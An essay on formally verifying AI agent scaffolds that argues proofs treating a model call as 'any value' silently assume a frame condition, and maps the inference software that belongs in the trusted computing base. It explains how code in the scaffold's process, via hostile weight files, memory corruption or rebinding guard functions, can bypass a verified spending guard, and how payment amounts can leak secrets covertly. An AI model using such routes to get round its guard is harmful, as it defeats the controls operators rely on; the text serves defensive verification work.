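# Model loading and inference software in the trusted computing base of agent verification

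## What a proof about an agent assumes when it calls a model

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer on someone's behalf by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of some event from recent emails. The model requests a search of the mailbox, reads the results, and requests a write to a file. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the scaffold (many authors write "harness"), builds the prompts, reads the replies and carries out the actions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) defines the scaffold as a control system that wraps a base model and fixes the interface between model calls and their environment. A model call is the point where the scaffold sends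 a prompt to the model and receives a reply.

Agents now send payments and change customer records, and some of their developers want more assurance than tests provide. Formal verification offers a computer-checked proof that a program has a stated property on every possible run. For an agent, such a proof usually covers the scaffold (the code around the model) and treats the model as a black box. Whether this is justified depends on the software that loads the model's weights (the billions of numbers produced by training) and computes its replies, which is seldom mentioned in the proof.

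### Why the proof stops at the model

A scaffold can be small. The one that Shashank (2026) verified in *FCP*, for an online store's returns desk, has a guarded core of 91 lines of Python. A model has no comparable text to reason about. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same prompt can yield different outputs, and that if a component refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a base.

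*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) goes further and offers a theorem. Trusted instructions and untrusted documents typically reach a model as one stream of tokens, the units of text it reads. The model can then tell instructions from data only by their content, some of which the attacker writes. The proof is a sketch, and its key step, that an attacker can forge input that crosses any learned boundary, comes close to restating the conclusion. But a verifier doesn't need the theorem to avoid assuming that the model will follow a rule, because nobody can currently prove that it will.

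So the rule goes into a part of the scaffold called the guard, which checks each proposed action before the scaffold carries it out. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the model proposes a refund or a change to an order, and a separate policy runtime decides whether to allow it. The runtime is written in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Bhattarai and Vu also separate proposing, deciding and executing, and the model only proposes. Persuasive text that changes the model's proposal can't change the decision function, because that function runs outside the model.

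### An agent that pays invoices

Take a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers, up to 10,000 euros a month. Invoices arrive as text. For each one the scaffold asks a model for the amount due, and a guard pays only if the month's total stays within the limit:

```
spent = 0
for invoice in inbox:
    amount = ask_model(invoice)     # 0 if the reply is not a number
    if amount > 0 and spent + amount <= LIMIT:
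        pay(invoice.supplier, amount)
        spent = spent + amount
```

The company wants a proof that no more than 10,000 euros leaves the account in a month. At the start, the agent has spent nothing. Suppose the total is within the limit when an invoice arrives. If the guard refuses the payment, the total doesn't change. If the guard pays, it has already checked that the new total is within the limit. So the limit holds after every invoice. This argument doesn't depend on the model's reply. If an attacker hides a line in an invoice that puts the amount at 900,000 euros and the model repeats it, the guard refuses. If the reply doesn't parse as a number, the agent pays nothing.

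The test `amount > 0` is necessary even though suppliers do not bill negative sums. Without it, a reply of −5,000 would pass the comparison and lower `spent`, which would let the agent spend 5,000 euros over the limit (assuming that the bank ignores a negative payment). Months of trials would miss this bug if the model never returned a negative amount. Attempting the proof would reveal it immediately, because the proof must hold for every amount the model could return, including −5,000.

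To test bugs of this kind, Shashank planted eight one-line faults in the returns-desk scaffold and let a solver choose the model's proposals freely. Six of them were invisible while the model followed the store's rules but became exploitable when it broke them. In a plain loop with no guard, every rule depended on the model's good behaviour, and the first attack the solver found was a 406-dollar refund in the first turn. With the intact guard, eight of the nine checkable rules held for every possible model output. The ninth was part of a contradiction that Shashank had planted in the rules.

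A spending limit is still a modest guarantee, because the agent will pay a forged invoice for 3,000 euros if the budget has room. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same problem on a banking benchmark. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against an agent whose scaffold has machine-checked security theorems. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Rules about totals or data flow cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one.

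### Any reply, and nothing else

The invoice proof depends on the value-only assumption, which is that a call to `ask_model` may return any value but has no other effect on the scaffold or the world.

Its first half looks generous, and it is. It covers honest mistakes, invented figures, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads) and a model that someone has trained to steal. Whatever the worst possible reply may be, the proof has already dealt with it. The second half concedes nothing. While the call runs, `spent` keeps its value, `LIMIT` stays at 10,000, the guard's code remains the code that somebody verified, and no payment leaves by another route. The proof needs all of this. It is also easy to leave unwritten, because a line of code that asks a question does not look like a line that could change the answer to a different one. (A formal version is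 a contract with a clause on what the call may change.)

Much of the literature treats a model as a source of arbitrary output. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) represents model replies as an "oracle trace", a sequence of arbitrary responses from which the system takes one element per consultation. The same sequence includes random numbers and clock readings. A model call is thus treated like reading a clock, which may return any time of day but isn't expected to rewrite the program. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes work that places the model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine. *Right to History* (2026) assumes that agents may produce arbitrary output and relies on a small trusted kernel to record what they do.

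Garby and colleagues wrote their scaffold as an interpreter in Lean, and their theorems hold for every oracle, where an oracle is a function that takes a position in the run and the conversation so far and returns a string. The proofs treat the real model as "just some fixed function". At run time, the same name refers to code marked unsafe, which sends the conversation over HTTP and returns the response text. Lean accepts this code in place of the function without a proof that the two agree. Applying the theorems to the running program therefore assumes that the HTTP client, which opens connections and parses bytes from outside, doesn't alter variables elsewhere in the program, as a mathematical function cannot. In this design, at least a network connection separates the scaffold from the model, whereas a scaffold that loads the weights into its own process doesn't have that separation.

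*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) explicitly specifies that the neural model has "strictly zero read/write access" to the component that checks its actions, and its induction proof assumes that the trusted base never changes. The access condition is trivially true of a neural network as a mathematical function, which can't read or write anything, but for the program that evaluates the network it depends on processes and permissions on a particular machine, and someone must check it there.

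### Metere's oracle and the interception of calls

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, May 2026) illustrates the assumption with a framework meant to prove that a running skill never goes beyond its manifest. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its manifest is a signed list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files under a certain path or transferring money.

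Metere treats the scripts and the model separately. The scripts are ordinary programs, and static analysis can bound what they do without running them. The model is "an adversarial non-deterministic oracle bounded only by the typed dispatch interface". To act, it must emit an envelope, which is a record of an operation, its arguments and a stated reason. A dispatch function, verified by a type checker, accepts an envelope only if the manifest declares the envelope's capability. By Metere's second theorem, no envelope with an undeclared capability can therefore reach the host machine's interfaces through the runtime (here the scaffold), whatever the model emits. Another method searches all sequences of envelopes up to a maximum length, 100 in the worked example, for an effect that is missing from the audit log. This search also assumes that the model may emit any envelope.

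Metere assumes only one thing about the model, that the runtime can intercept every envelope before it reaches a host interface. He calls this the sole structural assumption. The theorem also requires that no path to those interfaces bypass the dispatch function, which he would establish once, by inspection or with a separate analyser. He assumes that the runtime as a whole is correct. The companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), excludes attackers who have compromised the runtime's binary and weight-level attacks, such as poisoned training data.

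Each exclusion is reasonable alone, and Metere is more explicit about them than most, but together they leave out a case that matters here. Interception applies to requests, and an envelope is data that the model emits and the runtime reads. Suppose a weight file contains instructions, and the program that loads it runs them inside the runtime's own process. This is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker makes a program run instructions of the attacker's choosing with that program's permissions. These instructions emit no envelope and can call the operating system directly, so they bypass the dispatch function even though it is correct. Because the attack arrives through the weights and compromises the runtime, it falls under both exclusions, and the theorem does not cover it.

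### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the trusted computing base (TCB) of a guarantee is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold but that its proof does not cover. The term comes from work on secure operating systems in the 1970s. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used it for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on a component, whether or not it is reliable. For the invoice agent, the proof covers the guard's logic, while the TCB includes the Python interpreter, the operating system, the proof checker and the client library that connects to the bank. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly includes the interpreter, the storage backend and the host operating system in its TCB and excludes model output.

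Authors disagree about whether the model belongs in the TCB. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, put "LLM inference engines" outside it, along with summarizers and classifiers, because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an adversary. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the core model weights in the TCB, among the components whose compromise undermines the system. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise observe that in many agents the model has become a central part of the TCB.

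Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the model's output from the program that produces it. A guard can make the output harmless for the property in question, and then the output does not need to be trusted. That argument does not apply to an inference engine, which is a large program with open files and its own memory, and can do more than return a wrong answer. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a runtime defence for agents, notes that leaving the rest of the harness off its list of trusted parts does not remove the dependence on those parts of the host that intercept calls and protect the policy. *Agenra* (2026), a partly verified system for authorizing agents' actions, lists what its proofs do not cover, including the transport of JSON messages, the compiler and runtime, and "hidden effects", a term that roughly describes whatever the value-only assumption rules out.

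### Loading and running

The single line `ask_model(invoice)` depends on several pieces of software and data. The weight file holds the model's numbers. The tokenizer turns text into the numbered units a model reads, and back again. A chat template, a small template program that ships with the model, lays out the conversation as one text. The inference server holds the weights in memory, accepts requests and computes replies, and an output parser turns each reply into something the scaffold can use, here an amount in euros. Loading happens when the system starts, when a program opens the weight file and its accompanying files and rebuilds the model in memory. Running happens at every call, when the template, tokenizer, server and parser handle one prompt and one reply. Whoever published or altered the model files supplies the input to loading, and anyone who can send the company an invoice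 can supply part of the input to running.

The invoice proof assumes that `spent` starts at zero and the guard is intact. If the scaffold loads the model in its own process, that assumption depends partly on safe loading. Code that ran during loading could raise `LIMIT` to ten million, replace the guard with one that approves every payment, or use the bank credentials while bypassing the guard. A carefully written invoice could do the same in the middle of the month by exploiting a fault in the server or the parser. Either could happen even if the model read every amount correctly.

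The weights, considered only as numbers, fit the value-only assumption well, because however they are changed, the model still returns some reply or none. It is an open question which of the other components a proof may also replace with "any value": the file that stores the weights, the programs that read it, the tokenizer, the template, the server and the parser.

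## Write the assumption as a contract and test the proof against it

Before a verification tool can use the value-only assumption, someone has to write it as a contract, which is a short specification of what a piece of code needs from its caller, what it may change and what it guarantees on return. The invoice agent is small enough to do this by hand. One pass through its loop, with `p` for the prompt and `a` for the amount in the reply, looks like this:

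```
a := call_model(p);
if 0 ≤ a and spent + a ≤ limit then
    pay(a);
    spent := spent + a
```

(Zero now passes the guard, which is harmless because a payment of zero moves no money.)

The company cares about the money that has left its account, and no variable in the program holds that figure. The proof therefore adds one, `paid`. Verifiers call it a ghost variable, because it exists only for the proof and the compiler leaves it out. `pay(a)` adds `a` to `paid` if `a` is positive and adds nothing otherwise, since the bank ignores negative payments. The claim to prove, before the first invoice and after each one, is

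```
Inv:   paid = spent   and   spent ≤ limit
```

The company only asked for `paid ≤ limit`, but that is too weak to prove by induction. If the account had paid out 90 while `spent` was 0, a guard with a limit of 100 would allow another 100. The equation rules out that state by tying the guard's record to the bank's.

### Havoc and the proof

*Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software* (Leino, 2016) explains how to build a program verifier from a few rules. The verifier translates programs into Boogie, a small language made for proofs. Boogie represents an unknown result with the command `havoc a`, which sets `a` to any value. Leino calls the value "demonically chosen" because the proof must hold even for the worst choice. Most important here, `havoc(x)` leaves every variable other than `x` unchanged, according to lecture slides from EPFL.

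For a statement S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is what must hold before S runs so that S causes no error and, if it finishes, leaves Q true. The invoice proof needs four rules:

```
wp(x := E, Q)         =  Q with E in place of x
wp(havoc x, Q)        =  for all x, Q
wp(S; T, Q)           =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
wp(if G then S, Q)    =  (G implies wp(S, Q)) and (not G implies Q)
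```

The havoc rule follows from the command's meaning. Since `a` may end up with any value, Q is certain to hold afterwards only if it holds for every value of `a`.

The proof replaces `call_model(p)` with `havoc a` and works backwards from Inv through the two statements that the guard protects:

```
after the update      paid = spent  and  spent ≤ limit
before the update     paid = spent + a  and  spent + a ≤ limit
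before pay(a)         paid + max(a, 0) = spent + a  and  spent + a ≤ limit
```

The rule for `if` adds the case in which the guard refuses, and the rule for havoc puts "for all a" in front of everything:

```
for all a:
   if 0 ≤ a and spent + a ≤ limit:
        paid + max(a, 0) = spent + a  and  spent + a ≤ limit
   otherwise:
        paid = spent  and  spent ≤ limit
```

The last step is to show that Inv, which holds when the invoice arrives, implies this formula. If the guard rejects the invoice, the formula to prove is Inv. If the guard allows the payment, `a` is at least 0, so `max(a, 0)` equals `a` and the equation reduces to `paid = spent`, which follows from Inv. The inequality holds because it is the guard's second test. The verifier would also catch the bug with negative amounts described earlier, because without the test `0 ≤ a` the equation fails for every negative `a`.

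Leino's verifier covers an inbox of any length by first checking that Inv holds on entry to the loop, where both totals are 0 and the limit isn't negative. To represent an arbitrary iteration, it then "havocs" every variable that the loop body may change, which means giving it an arbitrary value. It assumes only Inv about these variables, runs the body once and checks Inv again.

### The frame condition

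A verifier reasons about a call from the contract and never looks at the code behind it. In Leino's encoding it checks the precondition, havocs the results and every variable in the contract's `modifies` clause, and then assumes the postcondition. The `modifies` clause is the frame condition. For the model call, the contract is:

```
procedure call_model(p) returns (a)
    requires true       // any prompt will do
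    modifies nothing    // the frame condition
    ensures true        // any reply is possible
```

This contract encodes as `havoc a`, so the proof above applies unchanged. It is also easy to write by accident. Cok and Leino note in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code* that in Dafny, the language Leino's verifier checks, a method with no `modifies` clause is not allowed to make any visible change, which is the strongest possible assumption. In JML, a specification language for Java, a method with no frame clause may change everything, which is the weakest.

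Now suppose the call may also change `spent` and `limit`. Its encoding becomes `havoc a, spent, limit`, and the formula has to hold for all values of all three. It doesn't. Take a limit of 100 and an agent that has already paid 90:

| | paid | spent | limit | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 90 | 90 | 100 | |
| After the call | 90 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After payment and update | 190 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

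The guard computes 0 + 100 ≤ 100 and pays. It ran as written, but a total of 190 has now left an account with a limit of 100.

The failure is subtler if the contract lets the call raise `limit` but not lower it or change `spent`. The verifier then accepts the proof of Inv. With 90 paid, the call could raise `limit` to 1,000 and return 900, after which `paid` and `spent` are both 990 and Inv still holds. The theorem is about the current value of `limit`, but the company meant 100. Whoever states the property should therefore compare `paid` with the initial value of `limit` or make `limit` a constant.

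A programmer might try to avoid the frame condition by copying `spent` and `limit` into local variables before the call and restoring them afterwards. This works in Boogie because a `modifies` clause can only list global variables and a callee cannot access its caller's local variables. On an ordinary computer, both kinds of variable are bytes in the memory of one process, and whether the callee can access them depends on what kind of code it is.

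### Four strengths of callee

How much of the proof still holds depends on the callee's powers. The table compares four levels of power against a safety property (the spending limit), termination (the agent reaches the end of its inbox) and confidentiality (information in the scaffold does not reach outsiders). Each row includes the powers of the rows above it.

| The callee can | Spending limit | Termination | Confidentiality |
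|---|---|---|---|
| return any value | holds | holds | only the prompt is exposed, through the reply |
| crash or never return | holds if the record of spending survives a restart | fails | the prompt is also exposed through whether and when the call returns |
| write the scaffold's memory | fails | fails | fails |
| act with the process's permissions | fails | fails | fails |

Even the weakest callee can leak information. Metere bounds what a model can reveal per request at log₂(n + 1) bits, because his dispatch function maps each request to one of n declared capabilities or to a refusal. That bound leaves out the request's arguments. The invoice agent's argument is the amount, and with a full budget of 10,000 euros, the guard accepts 10,001 different whole-euro amounts, which can encode about 13 bits. One payment could carry a four-digit code from the prompt to a dishonest supplier. A proof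 about the spending limit doesn't address this, so a company that wants to prevent such leaks has to keep secrets out of the prompt or prove a separate property about information flow.

A program proved safe can still overspend after a crash. Leino's rules ignore termination, so a call that never returns satisfies any condition on what holds afterwards. In *Cerise*, a method for verifying programs that share memory with unknown code, Georges, Guéneau and colleagues (2021) likewise count a machine failure as trivially safe, since a stopped machine can't damage anything. But an invoice agent will be restarted. If `spent` was stored only in memory, the new process starts at 0 in the middle of the month, and the 190 from the table recurs without any attacker. The scaffold therefore has to reload the month's total from a durable record. If the model software runs its own threads inside the scaffold's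 process, it can also crash that process between `pay(a)` and the update, so the scaffold should record each payment before making it. A contract can cover the milder case of a call that fails with an exception. Cok and Leino's notation has a clause for what must hold on such an exit, which here is that `spent` has its old value. A timeout that turns a late reply into 0 restores termination, provided the scaffold can interrupt the call.

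A callee that can write to the scaffold's memory can produce the counterexample above with a single write to `spent`. The guard still runs, but it checks figures the callee has chosen. The callee can also break confidentiality by overwriting the address to which the scaffold sends its monthly report. In practice, write access often gives the callee the strongest power as well, because a program's memory also holds the addresses of the functions it will call next.

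A callee that acts with the process's permissions can read the bank credentials, pay out 900 on its own and return 0, all without touching `spent`. The guard then pays nothing, `spent` remains at 90, and `paid` is 990. In the proof, this amounts to putting `paid` in the `modifies` clause. No check in the scaffold can stop the payment, because it never passes through the scaffold, but a monthly limit that the bank enforces would still hold. Flaws in weight files, their accompanying files and inference servers have given attackers both of the stronger powers, as later sections describe.

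### What the programming language can promise

Programmers have long had to call untrusted code from programs that must stay correct, and some can prove that the call is harmless. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) gives a logic for such proofs, with an example close to the invoice agent. A shop asks a buyer object to pay and passes it the shop's account so that it can make a deposit. The programmer must prove that the buyer won't empty the account, even though the buyer's code is unknown and possibly hostile.

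It can if withdrawals require a key object, the buyer has no way to reach the key before the call, and the shop's own module never hands the key out. Every method in the module must preserve this protection. In one faulty version, the withdrawal method checks the key correctly, but another public method lets anybody set a new key, and three short statements then drain the account.

Their logic must also handle calls back into the trusted module. Suppose the model library calls the scaffold's payment routine while the scaffold is waiting for a reply. If the library can only go through the guard, the nested payment changes `spent` and `paid` but preserves Inv, and the guard for the outer payment reads the new value of `spent`, so the proof succeeds. It would fail if the scaffold had computed the remaining budget before the call. With a limit of 100 and nothing spent, the nested call pays 100.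 The outer reply is also 100, which the stale budget of 100 still allows, so the total reaches 200.

All of this depends on what the language guarantees. Drossopoulou and colleagues assume a language in which code cannot forge an address and only a module's own methods can reach its private fields. Memory corruption breaks that assumption. As Georges and colleagues note, an out-of-bounds array access is undefined behaviour in C, so the definition of C no longer restricts what the program does next. A proof that only the guard writes to `spent` assumes that writes go where the source code directs them, so its conclusion no longer follows after a stray write. Writing the scaffold in a memory-safe language doesn't fix this if the scaffold loads a C++ inference library into its own process, because the library's stray writes land in the same memory.

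Python code in the same process can change the guard without a memory error. A Python module keeps its functions in an ordinary dictionary, and any code in the process can bind an existing name to a new function. If the scaffold calls a function `approve` in its guard module, Python looks the name up at every call. If a library rebinds that name during a model call, the scaffold runs the library's version on the next invoice. A leading underscore doesn't prevent this, because it marks a name as private only by convention. Copying `spent` to a local variable doesn't protect it either, since from version 3.13 Python code can write to its caller's local variables through the caller's frame object.

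### How verification tools record the assumption

Verification tools let an author attach a contract to code that the tool will not examine. In Dafny, the model call might be a single line:

```
method {:extern} CallModel(p: string) returns (a: int)
```

This line expresses the value-only assumption by omitting two clauses. It has no `ensures` clause, so `a` may be any integer, and no `modifies` clause, so nothing else changes.

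Dafny's *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page on the project's wiki, shows how a missing clause can make a contract contradict itself. Its example is a table of strings implemented in C#. The contract for the method that adds an entry described the new contents but had no `modifies` clause. Dafny could therefore infer both that the contents had changed and that they hadn't, and from this contradiction it could prove anything, including `false`. The wiki recommends writing a dummy implementation of each external method in Dafny, which won't verify if the contract contradicts itself, but cautions that a contract can pass this check and still be wrong. `CallModel` passes easily, since a dummy that always returns 7 and changes nothing satisfies its contract. The check doesn't test the production implementation of `CallModel`, which is several orders of magnitude larger than the dummy.

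Verus, a verifier for Rust, has an attribute named `external_body` that makes it accept a function's contract without checking the function's code. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong specification can subvert the tool's guarantees. The `assume_specification` directive makes Verus accept a contract for a function in someone else's library. The specification is then separate from the code it describes, according to Verus' *assume_specification* page. A reviewer can find these assumptions by searching for the two keywords, but an assumption in Lean can be harder to find. Lean lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but when a programmer substitutes outside code for a function at run time, as Garby and colleagues did with their HTTP client, the substitution adds no axiom and so doesn't appear in the list.

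None of these tools can test the assumption, because they have the contract but not the code. Dafny has an old option that turns every `assume` statement into something to prove, but an external method has no body to prove it from. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, part of the manual for an embedded-systems toolkit, says that only testing executes such trusted code. Tests catch accidental violations, but a thousand calls that leave `spent` unchanged are poor evidence about one call with a crafted file. Comparing `spent` before and after each call doesn't reliably detect an attack either, because the attacker can overwrite the saved copy too.

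### Adversarial in its replies only

In papers like Metere's, an "adversarial" model can return any value `a`, but the proof assumes it behaves correctly in every other way. The proof therefore covers attacks that work through the reply, such as prompt injection. It doesn't cover an attacker who runs code in the scaffold's process, because that attacker can also change `spent`, `limit` and `paid`, and the proven property does not hold for all values of those variables.

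Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) publish a ledger of the assumptions behind *PerMIT*, a protected memory for agents, which makes the restriction easy to see. Their Lean proofs cover any strategy the agent uses, over runs of any length, so long as the agent acts through a fixed set of operations such as writing, recalling and asking the user to confirm. One theorem guarantees that every argument to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, byte for byte, for that tool. It assumes, among other things, that stored blocks never change and that the display shows the user the true content. Both assumptions are in effect frame conditions. Code with write access to the program's memory could alter a block after the user had confirmed it, and the theorem would not cover that run.

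Verifiers for smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) take the opposite default and assume that an unknown call may change anything. Cyfrin Updraft's *Summary Implementations*, a lesson on the Certora prover, shows a proof failing because the program calls an outside contract whose effects the prover can't predict, so the prover "havocs" the state, meaning it allows the state to take any value. The engineer must then add a line that restricts what the call can do, in this case to the behaviour of contracts already given to the prover. The restriction may still be wrong, but because someone had to write it, a reviewer can ask for the reason. Agent proofs would also benefit from starting with a call that may change everything and requiring the author to justify each variable that it leaves alone.

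### Robust safety

One can prove the frame condition instead of assuming it. A program has robust safety if its property holds when it runs together with any other code, including code that an attacker wrote. The proof then has to cover instructions that nobody has seen, so it has to rely on properties of the machine or the language in which they run.

Cerise relies on the processor to restrict what unknown code can do. On a standard machine a pointer is just a number, so a program can compute a pointer to any address. On a capability machine a pointer also carries a permission, such as read-only, and the start and end of the range it covers. The hardware checks the permission and range at every access, and no instruction turns a plain integer into a pointer. Georges and colleagues prove that if a program can reach only safe values, meaning values that nobody can use to break an invariant,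 then running the program is safe whatever its instructions are. They call this a universal contract because it applies to arbitrary code. The person verifying a system proves the trusted part by hand and applies the universal contract at the jump into the unknown part. Both parts can share one address space. The proofs are machine-checked.

For the invoice agent, the scaffold would first clear its other pointers from the registers, then give the model software a read-only pointer to the prompt, a writable pointer to a small buffer for the reply, and a return entry point that it can jump to but not read. The model software then has no pointer that covers `spent` or `limit`, and the clause "modifies nothing" (apart from the reply buffer and the software's own memory) becomes a theorem. The universal contract allows the unknown code to run forever, so termination remains unproved. The idealised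 machine has memory and registers but no operating system, so the theorem doesn't cover code that reaches the bank through a system call.

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to attestation, which lets a component prove to others which code it is running. In the paper's main example, a verified client receives a result through an adversary and accepts it after checking that a known program produced and signed it. For a model call, attestation could establish which inference program computed a reply, but the reply could still be any value.

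WebAssembly, a portable bytecode that browsers run, offers similar protection in software. Programs come as modules that declare what they import and export. In *Iris-Wasm*, Rao, Georges and colleagues (2023) proved that an unknown module can affect another only through the functions the other exports, and used this to show that a stack library keeps its properties with any client. A scaffold that loaded its model software as such a module could not give it any function that leads to `pay`. It would also have to account for the host, the program that connects the modules, because host functions can do things that WebAssembly code can't, such as replacing entries in a module's table of functions. The proof concerns the WebAssembly 1.0 standard, so the engine that translates modules into machine code stays in the trusted computing base. The trusted module also needs its own proof. *CHC-based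 Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) notes that users must build such proofs by hand, and presents an automatic alternative.

Most inference software today mixes Python, C++ and GPU code on ordinary processors, so neither theorem applies to it. A company can get a coarser version of the same guarantee by running the model software in a separate process or on a separate machine that has no access to the bank credentials. The operating system or the network then enforces the frame condition. The company's proof must also assume that this enforcement mechanism and the code that reads the model's reply work correctly.

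## List the software between the weight file and the returned value

The four-line contract for `call_model` covers every program that runs between opening the weight file and assigning a number to `a`. Nobody can judge the contract without knowing which programs those are. Most of them appear neither in the proof nor in the scaffold's source code, so someone has to look for them on the machines where the agent runs.

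### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Earlier work on verified software suggests where to look. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. A year of bug reports on four unverified systems of the same kind included 12 protocol bugs.

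| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface layer: unverified code between the proved part and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | A server reads one client request as several commands |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports every program as verified if the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification lets a server carry out a repeated request twice |

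Several of the interface bugs have close parallels in the invoice agent. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape them inside a client's data, so a client could inject extra commands. A reply parser that splits the model's text at line breaks could have the same flaw. In Chapar, a failed attempt to send an oversized message broke a frame condition by leaving the first part of the message in a library's buffer. The library could attach that part to a later message, and servers then stored data that no client had sent.

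Another Verdi bug appeared on restart. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the saved snapshot, for instance because too many files were open, the server treated the snapshot as missing and answered as if the earlier operations had never happened. An invoice agent that read its spending record this way could overspend after a restart even though the record was still on disk.

The bugs were concentrated at the interface partly because Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from their search. Their sample of three research prototypes is also small. Still, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no interface-layer bugs. The interface code in these systems was typically a few hundred lines. A model call depends on far more code, and some of its input comes from people who would profit from a fault.

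### Follow one request from disk to reply

The inventory should start from the running system rather than an architecture diagram, which usually shows the model as a single box. On Linux, an administrator can list the libraries a process has loaded, its open files and connections, and the account it runs under. For each component, the company then asks who controls its input, what the component could do if that input were hostile, and whether it shares memory, credentials or files with the guard.

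Suppose the company downloads an open-weight model and serves it on its own hardware. The weight reader finds each block of numbers in the file and copies it into memory. Depending on the format, a hostile file may make the weight reader run instructions or write past the end of a buffer. The configuration reader takes the model's dimensions from an accompanying file, which can also name the class that builds the network, so the file's author can influence which code runs. Some models come with their own Python files, which the loader imports if the operator allows it. That code can do harm even if the loader has no bugs. All this input comes from the model's publisher, or from anyone who altered the files before they reached the company's disk.

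When an invoice arrives, the scaffold's client library sends the prompt to the server's front end, which parses the request. A template engine formats the conversation, using a template from the publisher and text from the supplier, either of whom may be hostile. The tokenizer also combines the publisher's vocabulary file with the supplier's text. If a request contains an image or video, a decoder unpacks it, often with C or C++ code that supports many more formats than the company needs. The invoice agent sends only text, but others with access to the server may be able to reach the decoder.

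Large models run on several GPUs, so the front end passes requests to worker processes over channels that carry serialized messages. Any process that can connect to a channel can send messages over it. A cache keeps intermediate results and reuses them when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. The workers launch GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, through a driver that runs partly inside the operating system. The sampler uses the resulting scores to pick each next token, and the tokenizer turns the tokens back into text.

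If the agent uses tool calls, a parser searches this text for a structured request. The client library decodes the server's response, and the reply parser extracts the amount. A supplier can influence what both parsers read through the wording of an invoice.

What this software shares with the guard is easy to overlook. A scaffold that uses a remote server may still import the tokenizer library to count prompt tokens, which puts the tokenizer in the guard's process. A scaffold that starts the server as a child process normally passes on its environment variables, including the bank key if the company keeps it there. A server that runs under the scaffold's account can usually overwrite the guard's source file or the saved value of `spent`, and the change takes effect at the next restart.

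Sometimes the guard shares a process with the agent by design. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs as a library inside the agent's process. Code with access to the interpreter can change the policy or skip the check. The paper also examines AIOS, where agents hosted by the server share its Python address space and can bypass the interface meant to control them.

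A company that rents a model through a provider's API has less software to list. The provider runs everything from the weight reader to the sampler on its own machines, so only the client library, the reply parser and any tokenizer the scaffold imports run alongside the guard.

### Wrong numbers and wrong addresses

The model's arithmetic is the easiest item to abstract. Its equations take a sequence of tokens and produce a score for each possible next token. They do not contain the variable `spent`, so the proof can represent the whole calculation as `havoc a`.

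The code that does the calculation also decides where in memory to read and write. Suppose the model has a table with 32,000 rows, one for each token, and a faulty tokenizer file produces a token numbered 40,000. Code that doesn't check the number reads memory beyond the end of the table. Similarly, if a file gives a layer a larger width than the program reserved space for, the code may write past the end of its buffer. The proof covers the wrong reply that results from storing a wrong number in the right place, but a number stored in the wrong place may overwrite `spent` if the scaffold is in the same process.

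A stray write by a GPU kernel usually stays in the GPU's memory. But the program that launches the kernels does similar address calculations for main memory, and llama.cpp can run an entire model on a CPU.

Optimizations add to this bookkeeping. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies the symptoms and root causes of bugs in five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and lists several of these optimizations. Paged attention splits the cache into blocks and uses a table to find them. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave a shared batch while it runs. In speculative decoding, a method that uses less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses.

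An error in this bookkeeping can put one customer's data into another customer's reply. This would breach confidentiality, but the spending limit would still hold because the scaffold still receives only a value. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists isolation inside the inference runtime as an open problem, citing batching, speculative decoding and shared caching of prompt prefixes. It calls for a definition of isolation between customers that does not rely on judging content, and for engines that give up a measurable amount of cache efficiency to provide that isolation.

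### Four treatments and a test

The company can treat each item on the list in one of four ways:

- Abstract it as a value, by putting `havoc` in its place in the proof.
- Isolate it, by running it where it cannot reach the guard's memory, credentials or files.
- Verify that its code satisfies the contract, including the frame condition.
- Trust it and say so, recording the version and the exact assumption.

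If the agent doesn't need a component, such as the video decoder, removing it is better still. Abstraction is enough on its own only for things that aren't programs, such as the weights as numbers. The company can also treat a program as something that could return any value, but it first needs a reason to believe that the program does nothing else, and that reason has to come from isolation, verification or explicit trust.

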